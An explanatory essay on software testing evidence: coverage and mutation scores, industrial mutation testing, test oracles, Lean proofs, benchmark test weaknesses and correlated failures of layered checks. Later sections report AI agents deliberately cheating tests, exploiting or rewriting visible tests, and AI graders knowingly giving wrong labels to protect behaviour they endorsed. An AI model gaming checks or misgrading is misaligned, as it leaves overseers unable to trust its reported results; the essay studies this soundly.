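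The kind of coverage made little difference, as statement coverage, branch coverage and a strict criterion similar to MC/DC ranked the subsets almost identically. Gligoric and colleagues also found that branch coverage predicted mutation scores at least as well as the more complex criteria they tried. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful sign of undertested code but that high coverage is a poor target.

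The normalised score understates the value of coverage, though. Tests with higher coverage reach more of the code where faults might be, and dividing by the number of mutants reached removes that benefit from the comparison. The random subsets also rarely had very high coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the MC/DC rule in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, might add expense without necessarily improving quality, but random samples of open-source tests are weak evidence about complete test suites built from aircraft requirements.

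### Whether mutants resemble real faults

Inozemtseva and Holmes counted the mutants that tests killed, so their result matters only if tests that kill more mutants also tend to find more real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues examined this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). They searched the histories of five Java programs for repairs and isolated 357 real faults that a test could reproduce. When developers repaired one of these faults, they also strengthened their tests to expose it, usually by adding or improving a single test. If the stronger test also killed mutants that the old tests had missed, Just and colleagues counted the fault as coupled to those mutants. A programmer who had written tests to kill those mutants earlier might have caught the fault.

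They found coupling for 73% of the faults. Of the remaining 95 faults, they judged that better operators could represent 32. The other 63, about 17% of all the faults, had no suitable operator. In 37 of these, the algorithm itself was wrong and the developers had to change or replace it. A subtler example was a program that multiplied two numbers to check whether either was zero, although a computer can also get zero by multiplying two nonzero numbers.

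Coverage gave less guidance. Just and colleagues looked at 480 cases in which a new or improved test exposed a fault, and in 258 of them (54%) the test did not increase statement coverage. A team that looked only at its coverage report would have seen no reason to write those tests. In 59% of these 258 cases the test killed additional mutants, but usually only a few, so a programmer's only sign of a missing test may be one or two surviving mutants in a long list.

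In 2014, Just and colleagues also used tools to generate about 35,000 test suites. Suites that detected a real fault tended to have higher mutation scores than suites that missed it, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran. Together, the generated suites detected 198 of the 357 known faults and missed the remaining 45%.

This study included only faults that developers had noticed, repaired and reproduced with a test. Such a collection cannot include faults that nobody has noticed, and those may resemble mutants least.

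### The dispute over holding size fixed

Just and colleagues did not hold the number of tests fixed, but Papadakis, Shin and colleagues did in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). They used 231 of the same Java faults as Just and colleagues and 68 faults from C programs, pooled the developers' tests with a large number of generated ones, and drew 10,000 random test sets of each size. Most correlations between the mutation score and detecting the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75 when size varied, but they dropped to about 0.05 to 0.20 when size was fixed. Papadakis and colleagues attributed most of the original correlation to size.

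But they also compared the 10% of test sets with the highest mutation scores with random sets of the same size. The high-scoring sets were significantly better at detecting 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults, with average improvements of 11% and 46%. So mutation scores were useful even where the correlation was weak. Papadakis and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault. Killing mutants unrelated to that fault can therefore raise a test set's score considerably.

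Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argued in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that comparing only test sets of equal size had misled researchers. When a developer sees an uncovered branch and writes a test for it, the new test raises coverage, makes the test set larger and may catch a fault. The coverage report helped by prompting that extra test, so researchers who hold size fixed exclude this benefit and then find little left. The number of tests is also a poor measure of effort, since one developer may put into a single long test what another splits into ten.

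Their other objection is that the usual correlation cannot reach 1 when one of the two quantities is a yes or no, such as whether a test set detects a fault. If the scores follow a bell curve and half of the test sets detect the fault, the highest correlation is about 0.80. If 90% of them detect it, the limit is 0.58.

Random sampling often produces such lopsided results. If a pool contains *K* tests that detect a fault, and each test set contains a share *s* of the pool, then the probability that a set detects the fault is approximately

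*p = 1 − (1 − s)ᴷ*

For one fault in Google's Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detect it. A random set containing 10% of the pool has about a 9% chance (0.9²³) of leaving out all 23, so about 91% of such sets detect the fault, and the correlation between mutation score and fault detection cannot exceed 0.56. For a fault in a charting library, 42% of the tests detect it. Nearly every set of every size detected that fault, so there was no variation to explain and the correlation was recorded as zero. That zero is therefore not evidence that mutation scores are uninformative, although a zero correlation is usually read that way.

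This explains at least some of the drop that Papadakis and colleagues reported. It is a weaker reply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who compared coverage with the share of mutants killed rather than with a yes-or-no result. The argument about causes applies to their study too, but a manager with a limited budget could still reasonably ask whether 100 tests chosen for coverage find more faults than 100 chosen another way.

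Chen and colleagues accept that question and propose another way to answer it. For each of the 231 real faults, they drew developers' tests at random and kept a test only if it covered new code, stopping when no remaining test did. They then followed the same procedure but kept only tests that killed new mutants. They repeated each procedure 100 times and compared the results with random sets of equal size. Both methods beat random choice. Until coverage reached its maximum, tests chosen for coverage were at least as good as the same number chosen for killing mutants. After that, coverage could no longer be used to choose tests, but mutants still led to useful ones. Choosing for coverage first and then for mutants worked best throughout.

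This is more useful to a working team than any of the correlations. Coverage is a quick way to find code that no test reaches, because it takes only one run of the tests. Mutation testing may need a run for every mutant, but it is worth the extra computation for the code that tests do reach. However, for each of the 231 faults, developers had already written at least one test that caught it, so the experiment measured how well each method selects from good tests, which is easier than thinking of them.

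### Later bug fixes in tested code

Ahmed and colleagues used later bug fixes as their evidence, so they didn't have to treat mutants as faults or deal with the question of test suite size. They took 49 open-source Java projects as they stood on December 1, 2014, and calculated the statement coverage and mutation score of each statement, block, method and class. They then counted the bug fixes each one received, stopping when developers changed the code for some other reason, since the old tests might no longer apply.

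The scores were poor at ranking code by its future faults. The correlations with later bug fixes were mostly between −0.10 and −0.20, so better-tested code needed only slightly fewer fixes. A simple division worked much better:

| Part of the program | Average later fixes if tests covered it | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Block | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Method | 0.40 | 0.87 |

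The figures for blocks and methods are per line. Code with a mutation score of at least 75% also needed about half as many fixes as code with a lower score. Covered classes needed more fixes than uncovered ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because a class counted as covered if tests ran even one statement in it.

Bug fixes reflect what a team cares about better than mutants do, because somebody thought each fix worth making. But the measurement was rough. A program sorted the changes by their descriptions, and it recognised only 43% of the bug fixes in a check against human labels. Projects also chose what to test, so careful programmers may have written both better code and more tests. The halving therefore doesn't measure what a team would gain by adding tests. It is still consistent with the other studies in that having some tests rather than none matters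 more than a few points on the score, so few teams should feel safer because coverage went from 84% to 87%.

### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Google could not run every test on every possible mutant. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google normally runs 500 million tests a day for 60,000 code changes. Its tool therefore makes mutants only in lines that a change touches and that tests already cover. It makes one mutant per line, skips code such as logging statements where a mutant would rarely lead to a useful test, and shows at most seven surviving mutants per file.

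The surviving mutants appear during code review. A reviewer can ask the author to deal with one, and the author can mark it as not useful, which helps Google's engineers decide which mutants to leave out in future. Nobody sees a mutation score. Google uses mutation testing to direct the attention of people already reading the change, not to approve changes without them.

Petrović and colleagues analysed almost 15 million mutants from six years of this practice. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote when they changed it, and the fewer new mutants survived. Files in projects that used only coverage showed no such increase in testing. Petrović and colleagues checked and rejected several other explanations, such as larger changes, but projects chose whether to join, so keener teams may account for some of the difference.

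They also went back to 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had fixed. For 70% of them, a mutant would have survived in the faulty code and the test that came with the fix would have killed it. That is close to the 73% that Just and colleagues found in open-source programs. The 70% is an upper limit on the share of bugs that this kind of warning could have prevented, because the programmer would also have had to take the mutant seriously and write the right test. No obvious mutation operator could have imitated 23 of the 50 uncoupled bugs that the researchers read closely. Mutants can help show whether a programmer has carried out a method correctly, but they give little help when the method was wrong, and they can't help with the sofa rule either.

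Meta, which owns Facebook, has moved from fixed operators towards mutants that resemble its own past faults. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes a Facebook tool that learned its operators partly automatically. A later system, ACH, deployed in October 2024 and described in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to write the mutants. The model receives a piece of code and a description of an earlier privacy fault, and writes a version of the code with a similar fault. ACH then prompts the model to judge whether the mutant is equivalent to the original, and prompts it again to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. The system runs the test to confirm that it does.

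ACH examined 10,795 classes, which are units of code, and produced 571 tests. Of these, 277 did not execute any new lines, so judging tests by line coverage would have meant discarding almost half of them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but thought only 36% were relevant to privacy. In 93 of a sample of 381 mutants, the model had changed only the comments, for example by adding one that described a bug without changing the code to create it. Removing comments before the equivalence check solved most of this problem.

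These tests guard against bugs introduced by future changes and are written as if the present code were correct. If ACH worked on the shop's faulty function, it could write a test requiring a $5 charge on a $50 order, just as the careless programmer did. A person reviewing the test might notice the mistake, but automated approval probably would not catch it.

Since September 2025 Meta has also generated tests meant to catch a fault in a change before engineers merge it. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model works out what a change is for, lists ways it could go wrong, and builds mutants of the old code with those faults. The model then writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutants, and the system runs them on the new code. A failure shows that the change has altered some behaviour. If the shop's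 old code had correctly used "50 or more", a test of a $50 order would pass on the old version and fail on the new one.

The failure does not show whether the programmer meant to alter that behaviour. Automated judges filtered out many of the harmless cases, which cut the human review work by about 70%. The researchers then asked 41 engineers whether the altered behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures. Answering took a few minutes, so avoiding four serious failures may justify 33 false alarms. Becker and colleagues do not report how many faults in the same changes the system missed, so readers cannot calculate its removal rate and compare it with a reviewer's.

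### Neuron coverage

Coverage is harder to apply to a neural network because the code that runs it performs largely the same multiplications and additions for every input. Testing the network on a single picture can run nearly all of that code while leaving almost everything the network has learned untested.

In 2017 Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed neuron coverage as a replacement in their paper on the testing tool DeepXplore. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from earlier in the network into one output, called its activation. The measure is

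*neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input ÷ all neurons*

DeepXplore altered inputs such as road images to find ones that activated neurons earlier tests had not, and that made several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of wrong answers. But because it also searched for disagreement directly, its success was not clear evidence that activating more neurons helps find errors.

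Critics doubted that the comparison with code holds. A programmer writes a branch because two cases need different treatment, so an untested branch means that one of those cases hasn't been tested. A neuron that exceeds a threshold need not correspond to any case a person would recognise, and networks often represent one feature across many neurons. The threshold is also arbitrary. If it is low, a handful of ordinary inputs can activate most of a network and bring the score close to its maximum, even though few inputs have been tested. Combinations of neurons also matter, and activating each neuron once covers very few of them.

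Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the measure directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified existing methods for making adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, so that the inputs also activated a wider range of neurons. As neuron coverage rose, the tests found fewer defects, the inputs looked less natural, and the network's answers were more concentrated in a few categories.

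## How a test decides that an output is right

A computer can run the shop's delivery function on every possible order up to $1,000 in moments, but the results are useful only if there is a way to tell a right charge from a wrong one. A test suite can have full coverage and a perfect mutation score and still contain a wrong expected value, as in the careless programmer's test of a $50 order. Researchers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding what an output should have been. That decision is hard to automate because it depends on what people wanted, which may not be recorded in the code.

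### Five kinds of oracle

| Oracle | Example from the shop | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Exact expected value | A non-member's $50 order costs $0 to deliver | Whoever wrote the value misunderstood the rule |
| Crash | No order total makes the program stop with an error | A wrong charge that causes no error |
| Another implementation | The new price code charges the same as the old | A mistake that both versions contain |
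| Relation between outputs | Adding a $10 item never raises the delivery charge | Any fault that leaves the relation true |
| AI grader | A model judges whether a reply to a complaint is accurate | The grader's own errors and preferences |

The faulty delivery function never crashes and never charges more for a larger basket, so neither check would reveal its mistake on $50 orders. Comparing it with the old price code would reveal the mistake only if the old code handled those orders correctly.

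Checking for crashes is easy because nobody has to know the right answer. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looked only for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 proposed repairs that researchers had labelled as faulty. Those repairs came from an older generation of automatic repair tools, and a crash check would do worse on code whose mistakes are mostly in its business rules.

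Differential testing, which compares a program with another implementation, can correct human judgments. In a study that Wu and colleagues summarise, researchers used generated tests to compare 257 patches already labelled correct with the developers' own fixes. The tests flagged 16 patches, of which ten were wrong and six were false alarms. Somebody still has to interpret each difference, because two versions can differ where either behaviour is acceptable or on an input that should never occur.

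Metamorphic testing checks relations between outputs, which helps when nobody knows the exact answer. A person can't say which of a million pages a search engine should return, but knows that a narrower search should not return more pages.

AI graders can judge outputs that have many acceptable versions, such as a chatbot's replies, but they are not neutral. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, cite research in which language models favoured their own output. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a round-up of research, reports that graders based on Anthropic's Claude knowingly gave the wrong label up to 86% of the time when the right one would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. That figure is a maximum from cases with a specific conflict of interest, so it does not indicate how often a grader would misjudge a reply to a customer.

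### Proof checkers

The strongest oracle is a proof checker, a program that verifies a mathematical proof written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from what came before. A proof covers every case the theorem mentions, whereas tests only sample the possible inputs. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

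In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. No reviewer could read that much code, but reviewers don't need to check the logic because Lean checks it.

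The work exposed errors in the published human arguments, most of them minor. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem and had to prove the theorem another way. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, calls it a key theorem in the classification and notes that it is true even though the old proof was wrong.

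People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is short, but nearly every phrase in it depends on a definition. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gave a version in Lean years before Axiom's proof, and it had to cover 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. Lean would accept a proof even if somebody had defined "simple group" so narrowly that it left out the difficult cases, which would make the theorem easy to prove and almost worthless.

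A reader must also check what the proof assumes. Van Doorn wanted only to write down the statement, so the file included an axiom that makes any claim count as proved. That was reasonable for a statement without a proof, but an AI agent that added such an axiom to a real proof could "prove" anything. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) therefore recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault in the checker.

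Programmers can use the same method on software. They could prove that the delivery function charges nothing if and only if the total is more than $50 or the customer is a member. The proof would be valid, but the shop would go on overcharging because the rule is wrong. Still, comparing a one-line formal rule with an advertisement is much easier than reviewing a whole program, so proof greatly reduces human checking where somebody can write the rule down, which nobody has done for most business software.

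### How often code that passes its tests is wrong

Much of the evidence on ordinary tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected for quality. In each task, an AI agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code, then writes a patch. The benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, which the agent has not seen. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed, so a patch can break another part of the program and still pass.

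*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests and applied them to 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, a database program needed its password as text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

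Yu and colleagues used a language model to write tests for lines near each patch that existing tests had not reached. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches, similar to mutants, and tests to reject them. Adding the tests for unreached lines raised the number of tasks in which a patch that passed the original tests failed the new ones from 190 to 198. Adding the tests based on wrong patches raised it to 251. The original tests had mostly run the relevant code but had not checked enough of what it did.

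A stricter test can also reject a correct patch just because it differs from the official fix. Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and repaired or removed them. Even without those tasks, 1,683 of the 11,041 patches, about 15%, would be rejected, so overly strict tests don't explain most of the result. An earlier project, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same patches. The measured error rate therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers test the patches, and 20% may be too low.

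The 2025 study of "solved issues" shows why it is hard to determine precisely how often passing patches are wrong. The researchers examined 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all of each project's available tests exposed 68 as faulty (8%), and comparison with the official fixes flagged 260 (30%). People then examined 77 of the flagged patches and, according to Wu and colleagues, judged 22 incorrect and four correct but could not decide about the other 51. The problem descriptions often did not make clear which behaviour was right.

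Sometimes the tests don't cover the requested change. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examined 212 code changes by hand and found cases where the model had returned the original code unchanged. The existing tests still passed because none of them covered the bug.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, also has faulty tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject good work because they require details that the instructions never mention. Others check too little, which human reviewers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and an automated audit in 4.1%. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

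Code that passes its tests may also be unacceptable for reasons that no test covers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after adjusting for that strictness, METR found that about half of the passing AI patches would not be merged. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

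Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style rather than wrong outputs, and others for breaking unrelated code or failing to solve the problem. *METR Research Update* describes an earlier METR comparison on 18 much larger tasks, in which agents also often wrote working code that a project could not use without changes. In the 2026 study, the agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and the newest model dated from September 2025. Current models might do better, especially with feedback.

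Human judgment is an imperfect oracle too. If maintainers reject a third of the patches that their own projects once accepted, some of their decisions must depend on who is reviewing. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and all agreed on only 118.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

SWE-bench has an advantage over many workplaces because people wrote its original tests without seeing the agent's code. At a company, the same agent may write both the code and the tests, and if it misreads the shop's promise, the same mistake can end up in both.

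In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how well tests written by five language models detect faults in the models' own code. Each model wrote solutions to programming exercises, and the researchers kept only faulty ones. They then asked the same model for tests. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty code, detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new conversation, with only the task description, detected about 25%.

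Seeing the code seems to have caused the problem. When models saw the faulty code along with the description, detection was 13 percentage points lower on average than with the description alone, and only about two points higher than with the code alone. Telling the models to reason step by step did not recover the loss. The tests ran at least 95% of the lines on average in both workflows, so missing coverage doesn't explain it. Tests written by models that had seen the code often exercised the faulty behaviour more, which suggests that the models wrote the wrong expected answers.

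The rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues left out programs that crashed or failed most of the benchmark's tests, and for each exercise used the fault that was hardest to expose. The gap between 14% and 25% is more informative than either number. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly reports that models that saw buggy code wrote more tests confirming the bug, and fewer exposing it, than models that saw the repaired version.

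Tests written from the description still missed three-quarters of the faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), researchers gave models both a description of the correct behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults, but the resulting tests still detected at most about 30% of them. Since the models already had the right inputs, the remaining difficulty was largely in working out the correct output.

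Stronger models with clearer instructions can do much better. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from detailed specifications, five times each. All 15 programs passed hidden tests, so there was no misreading for the tests to share. To see what the model's own tests would catch, the researchers ran them on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. They detected 85.1% on average. A second instance of the same model, which wrote tests from the specification before it saw the code and then added more, detected 95.4%. (A verifier from another company did no better than the builder.)

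Both sets of tests caught most of the 46 faults equally often. The gain came from 11 faults in two of the services. The builder had programmed some subtle rules correctly but never tested them, so a later change could have broken them without any test failing. This weakness differs from the one Konstantinou and colleagues measured, and it can exist even when the model has interpreted everything correctly.

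When it worked from the specification alone, the separate verifier also raised at least one question about an unclear requirement in 91% of runs. In the shop, a question about what happens at exactly $50 would let the owner correct the rule before anyone wrote code or tests from it.

The program that runs the tests can also give a false verdict. Sion and April found that theirs called some tests incorrectly, so those tests failed on every program. A release gate using the raw results would have blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. UTBoost reports a similar weakness in SWE-bench Verified, where repairing the software that reads test results changed the verdict on 79 patches before any new tests were added.

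### When passing becomes the goal

A test is weaker evidence about a program after somebody has repeatedly adjusted the program to pass it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) used AI-generated tests to check patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for 449 tasks. Of the 229 patches that passed at the first attempt, 50 (22%) failed the developers' hidden tests. The model then revised the other 220, using the test results as feedback. Only 22 of these then passed the generated tests, and 14 of the 22 (64%) failed the hidden ones. Part of the difference in failure rates is that the revised patches were for tasks the model had already found difficult. Even so, a pass after revision was much weaker evidence of a correct patch than a pass at the first attempt.

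*SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then scored the resulting programs on both the visible tests and a hidden set. High scores on the visible tests could substantially overstate how well a program met its specification, especially on longer tasks. Some agents deliberately exploited the tests, but more often they built features that did not work properly together.

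Models vary widely in how often they deliberately cheat. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Of the 20 models, the seven with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

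A completed task is therefore much better evidence from some models than from others. The rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios and may not apply to a particular company's work. Even at the lowest rate, a company whose agents finished 1,000 tasks a day would get about eight dishonest results daily, and its tests might pass them.

### Scenarios that the coding agent cannot see

One remedy is to keep some checks away from the agent. McCarthy says that StrongDM's agent soon took shortcuts to pass narrowly written tests, and that an agent can also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of observed attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

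Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares hiding the scenarios from the agent to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but effective. Hiding them stops the agent from editing them or writing code to fit their exact wording. SpecBench also used hidden scenarios to discover that visible scores were too high.

However, the protection weakens each time the agent learns a result. In the overfitting study, researchers hid the generated tests and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Many patches that passed after revision still failed the developers' tests. Wu and colleagues argue that a test no longer counts as unseen once its result has influenced the code. A team would need to reserve some scenarios for a final check and replace them after the agent had received feedback from them. Scenarios taken from public projects are also weaker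 because the model may have been trained on them.

A weak test can pass wrong outputs even when it is hidden from the agent. The agents in SWE-bench never saw the tests used to grade their patches, yet Yu and colleagues rejected a fifth of the patches that passed. Hidden tests can also be unfair if they check for a requirement that nobody gave the agent, as OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

StrongDM's measure can also hide faults, because it is an average. If 2% of the shop's scenarios involved a $50 order, satisfaction could be 98% even if every one of those customers paid too much. To catch such faults, a team would have to report each important rule separately and treat a single confirmed violation as a failure. McCarthy gives no figures for how many faults the scenarios catch or miss, so the argument for them depends on the reasoning and on experiments elsewhere.

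Who writes the scenarios matters more than where the team stores them. If an AI model derives them from the shop's written rule of "over $50", the scenarios will contain the same mistake as the rule, however well the team hides them. Someone who remembers the advertisement has to supply a scenario with a $50 order and the correct charge.

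## Why several checks miss the same fault

The case for checking software in layers assumes that checks miss faults independently. If three checks each miss 18% of faults, the chance that all three miss the same fault is then 0.18³, or about 0.6%. Under that assumption, a team could build a reliable process from mediocre checks and replace a human reviewer with another independent check that has a similar miss rate.

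This breaks down when some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose 90% of faults are easy, and each check misses an easy fault with probability 0.1. The other 10% are hard, and each check misses a hard fault with probability 0.9. Each check still misses 18% of faults on average (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), but the share that all three miss is

*0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0738*

That is 7.4%, more than twelve times what independence predicts. If the program starts with 1,000 faults, this is what happens to them:

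| | Easy faults left | Hard faults left | Share of arriving faults removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | |
| After one check | 90 | 90 | 82% |
| After two checks | 9 | 81 | 50% |
| After three checks | 1 | 73 | 18% |

The checks are equally good, but the last one removes only 18% of the faults that reach it because the earlier checks have already removed nearly all the easy ones. The escape-rate formula still gives the right result, but only if it uses these lower removal rates for the later checks.

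Checks have correlated failures when they miss the same fault more often than independent checks would. This can happen even if the checks don't influence each other. In the example, a check's chance of finding a particular fault doesn't depend on what the other checks did. But a miss is evidence that the fault is hard to find. The chance that a fault is hard is 10% before any check runs and 50% after one check has missed it, so the next check is more likely to miss it too.

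### How varying difficulty links the misses

Researchers first worked out the mathematics for N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped the versions would fail on different inputs, so the majority would nearly always be right.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered all the programs that people might have written for the same task. For each input *x*, *θ(x)* is the share of those programs that would fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. A program picked at random fails on *x* with probability *θ(x)*. Averaging *θ(x)* over the inputs that occur in real use gives the program's overall failure probability, *E[θ]*.

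Now pick another program at random, without regard to the one already picked. Both fail on *x* with probability *θ(x)²*, so the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of the squares, *E[θ²]*. The variance of any quantity is the average of its squares minus the square of its average. Rearranging that gives

*P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)*

Assuming independence gives only the *E[θ]²* term. Since a variance can't be negative, two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult. The same formula works for checks if *θ* is the chance of missing a particular fault. In the example above, the squared average is 0.0324 and the variance is 0.0576. Their sum, 0.09, matches the 90 faults out of 1,000 left after two checks.

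Failures can be rare and still be far from independent. Eckhardt and Lee described a hypothetical case in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. But they assumed that some inputs are harder than others, and under that assumption it would take 17 versions to do that well. Five versions would still cut failures about a hundredfold, so redundancy helps here, but much less than the calculation that assumes independence suggests.

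Voting among separately written versions of a program can also make things worse. If 60% of programmers would write code that mishandles a certain input, a majority vote among enough versions will almost always be wrong on that input. A series of checks doesn't have this problem, because a fault escapes only if every check misses it. But if each check misses a fault nine times in ten, adding more checks of the same kind is a slow way to catch it.

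The formula is hard to use for predicting an actual escape rate because, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out, the result depends on the variance, which is difficult to estimate. A team can be sure that multiplying average miss rates for repeated checks of one kind underestimates the escape rate, but it may not know by how much.

### Checks that find different faults hard

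Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions came from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use deliberately different methods, so that an input could be hard for one team and easy for another. With difficulty *θ_A* for method A and *θ_B* for method B, the result becomes

*P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)*

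The covariance is positive if the methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, different methods could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of the faults that are easy for them and 90% of the faults that are hard for them. For each check, 10% of faults are hard, so it misses 18% overall. If the faults that are hard for one check are easy for the other, 80% of faults are easy for both, and the share that both miss is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 2.6%. Independent checks would both miss 3.2%, and checks that shared the same hard faults would both miss 9%. Each check's average miss rate is 18% in all three cases, so a team can't use that rate to tell which case applies.

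In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied both models to methods of finding faults in a single program. They thought separately written programs were unlikely in practice to fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. They thought a better-than-independent result was more plausible for fault-finding methods, since reading code and running it can expose very different faults.

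### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another.

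Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the 241 output values from each run with those of a reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

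To check that chance could not explain the excess, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate *P*, the probability that two or more would fail on the same input if failures were independent. For *n* inputs and *K* observed coincidences, the test statistic is

*z = (K − nP) ÷ √(nP(1 − P))*

The test statistic is the gap between the observed and expected counts, measured in standard deviations. Any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and the calculated value was 100.51.

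Researchers found 45 faults in programs that students had written for the same problem, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. One part of the problem required deciding whether three points lay on a straight line. Some students checked whether the angle between the points was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37 of those same inputs.

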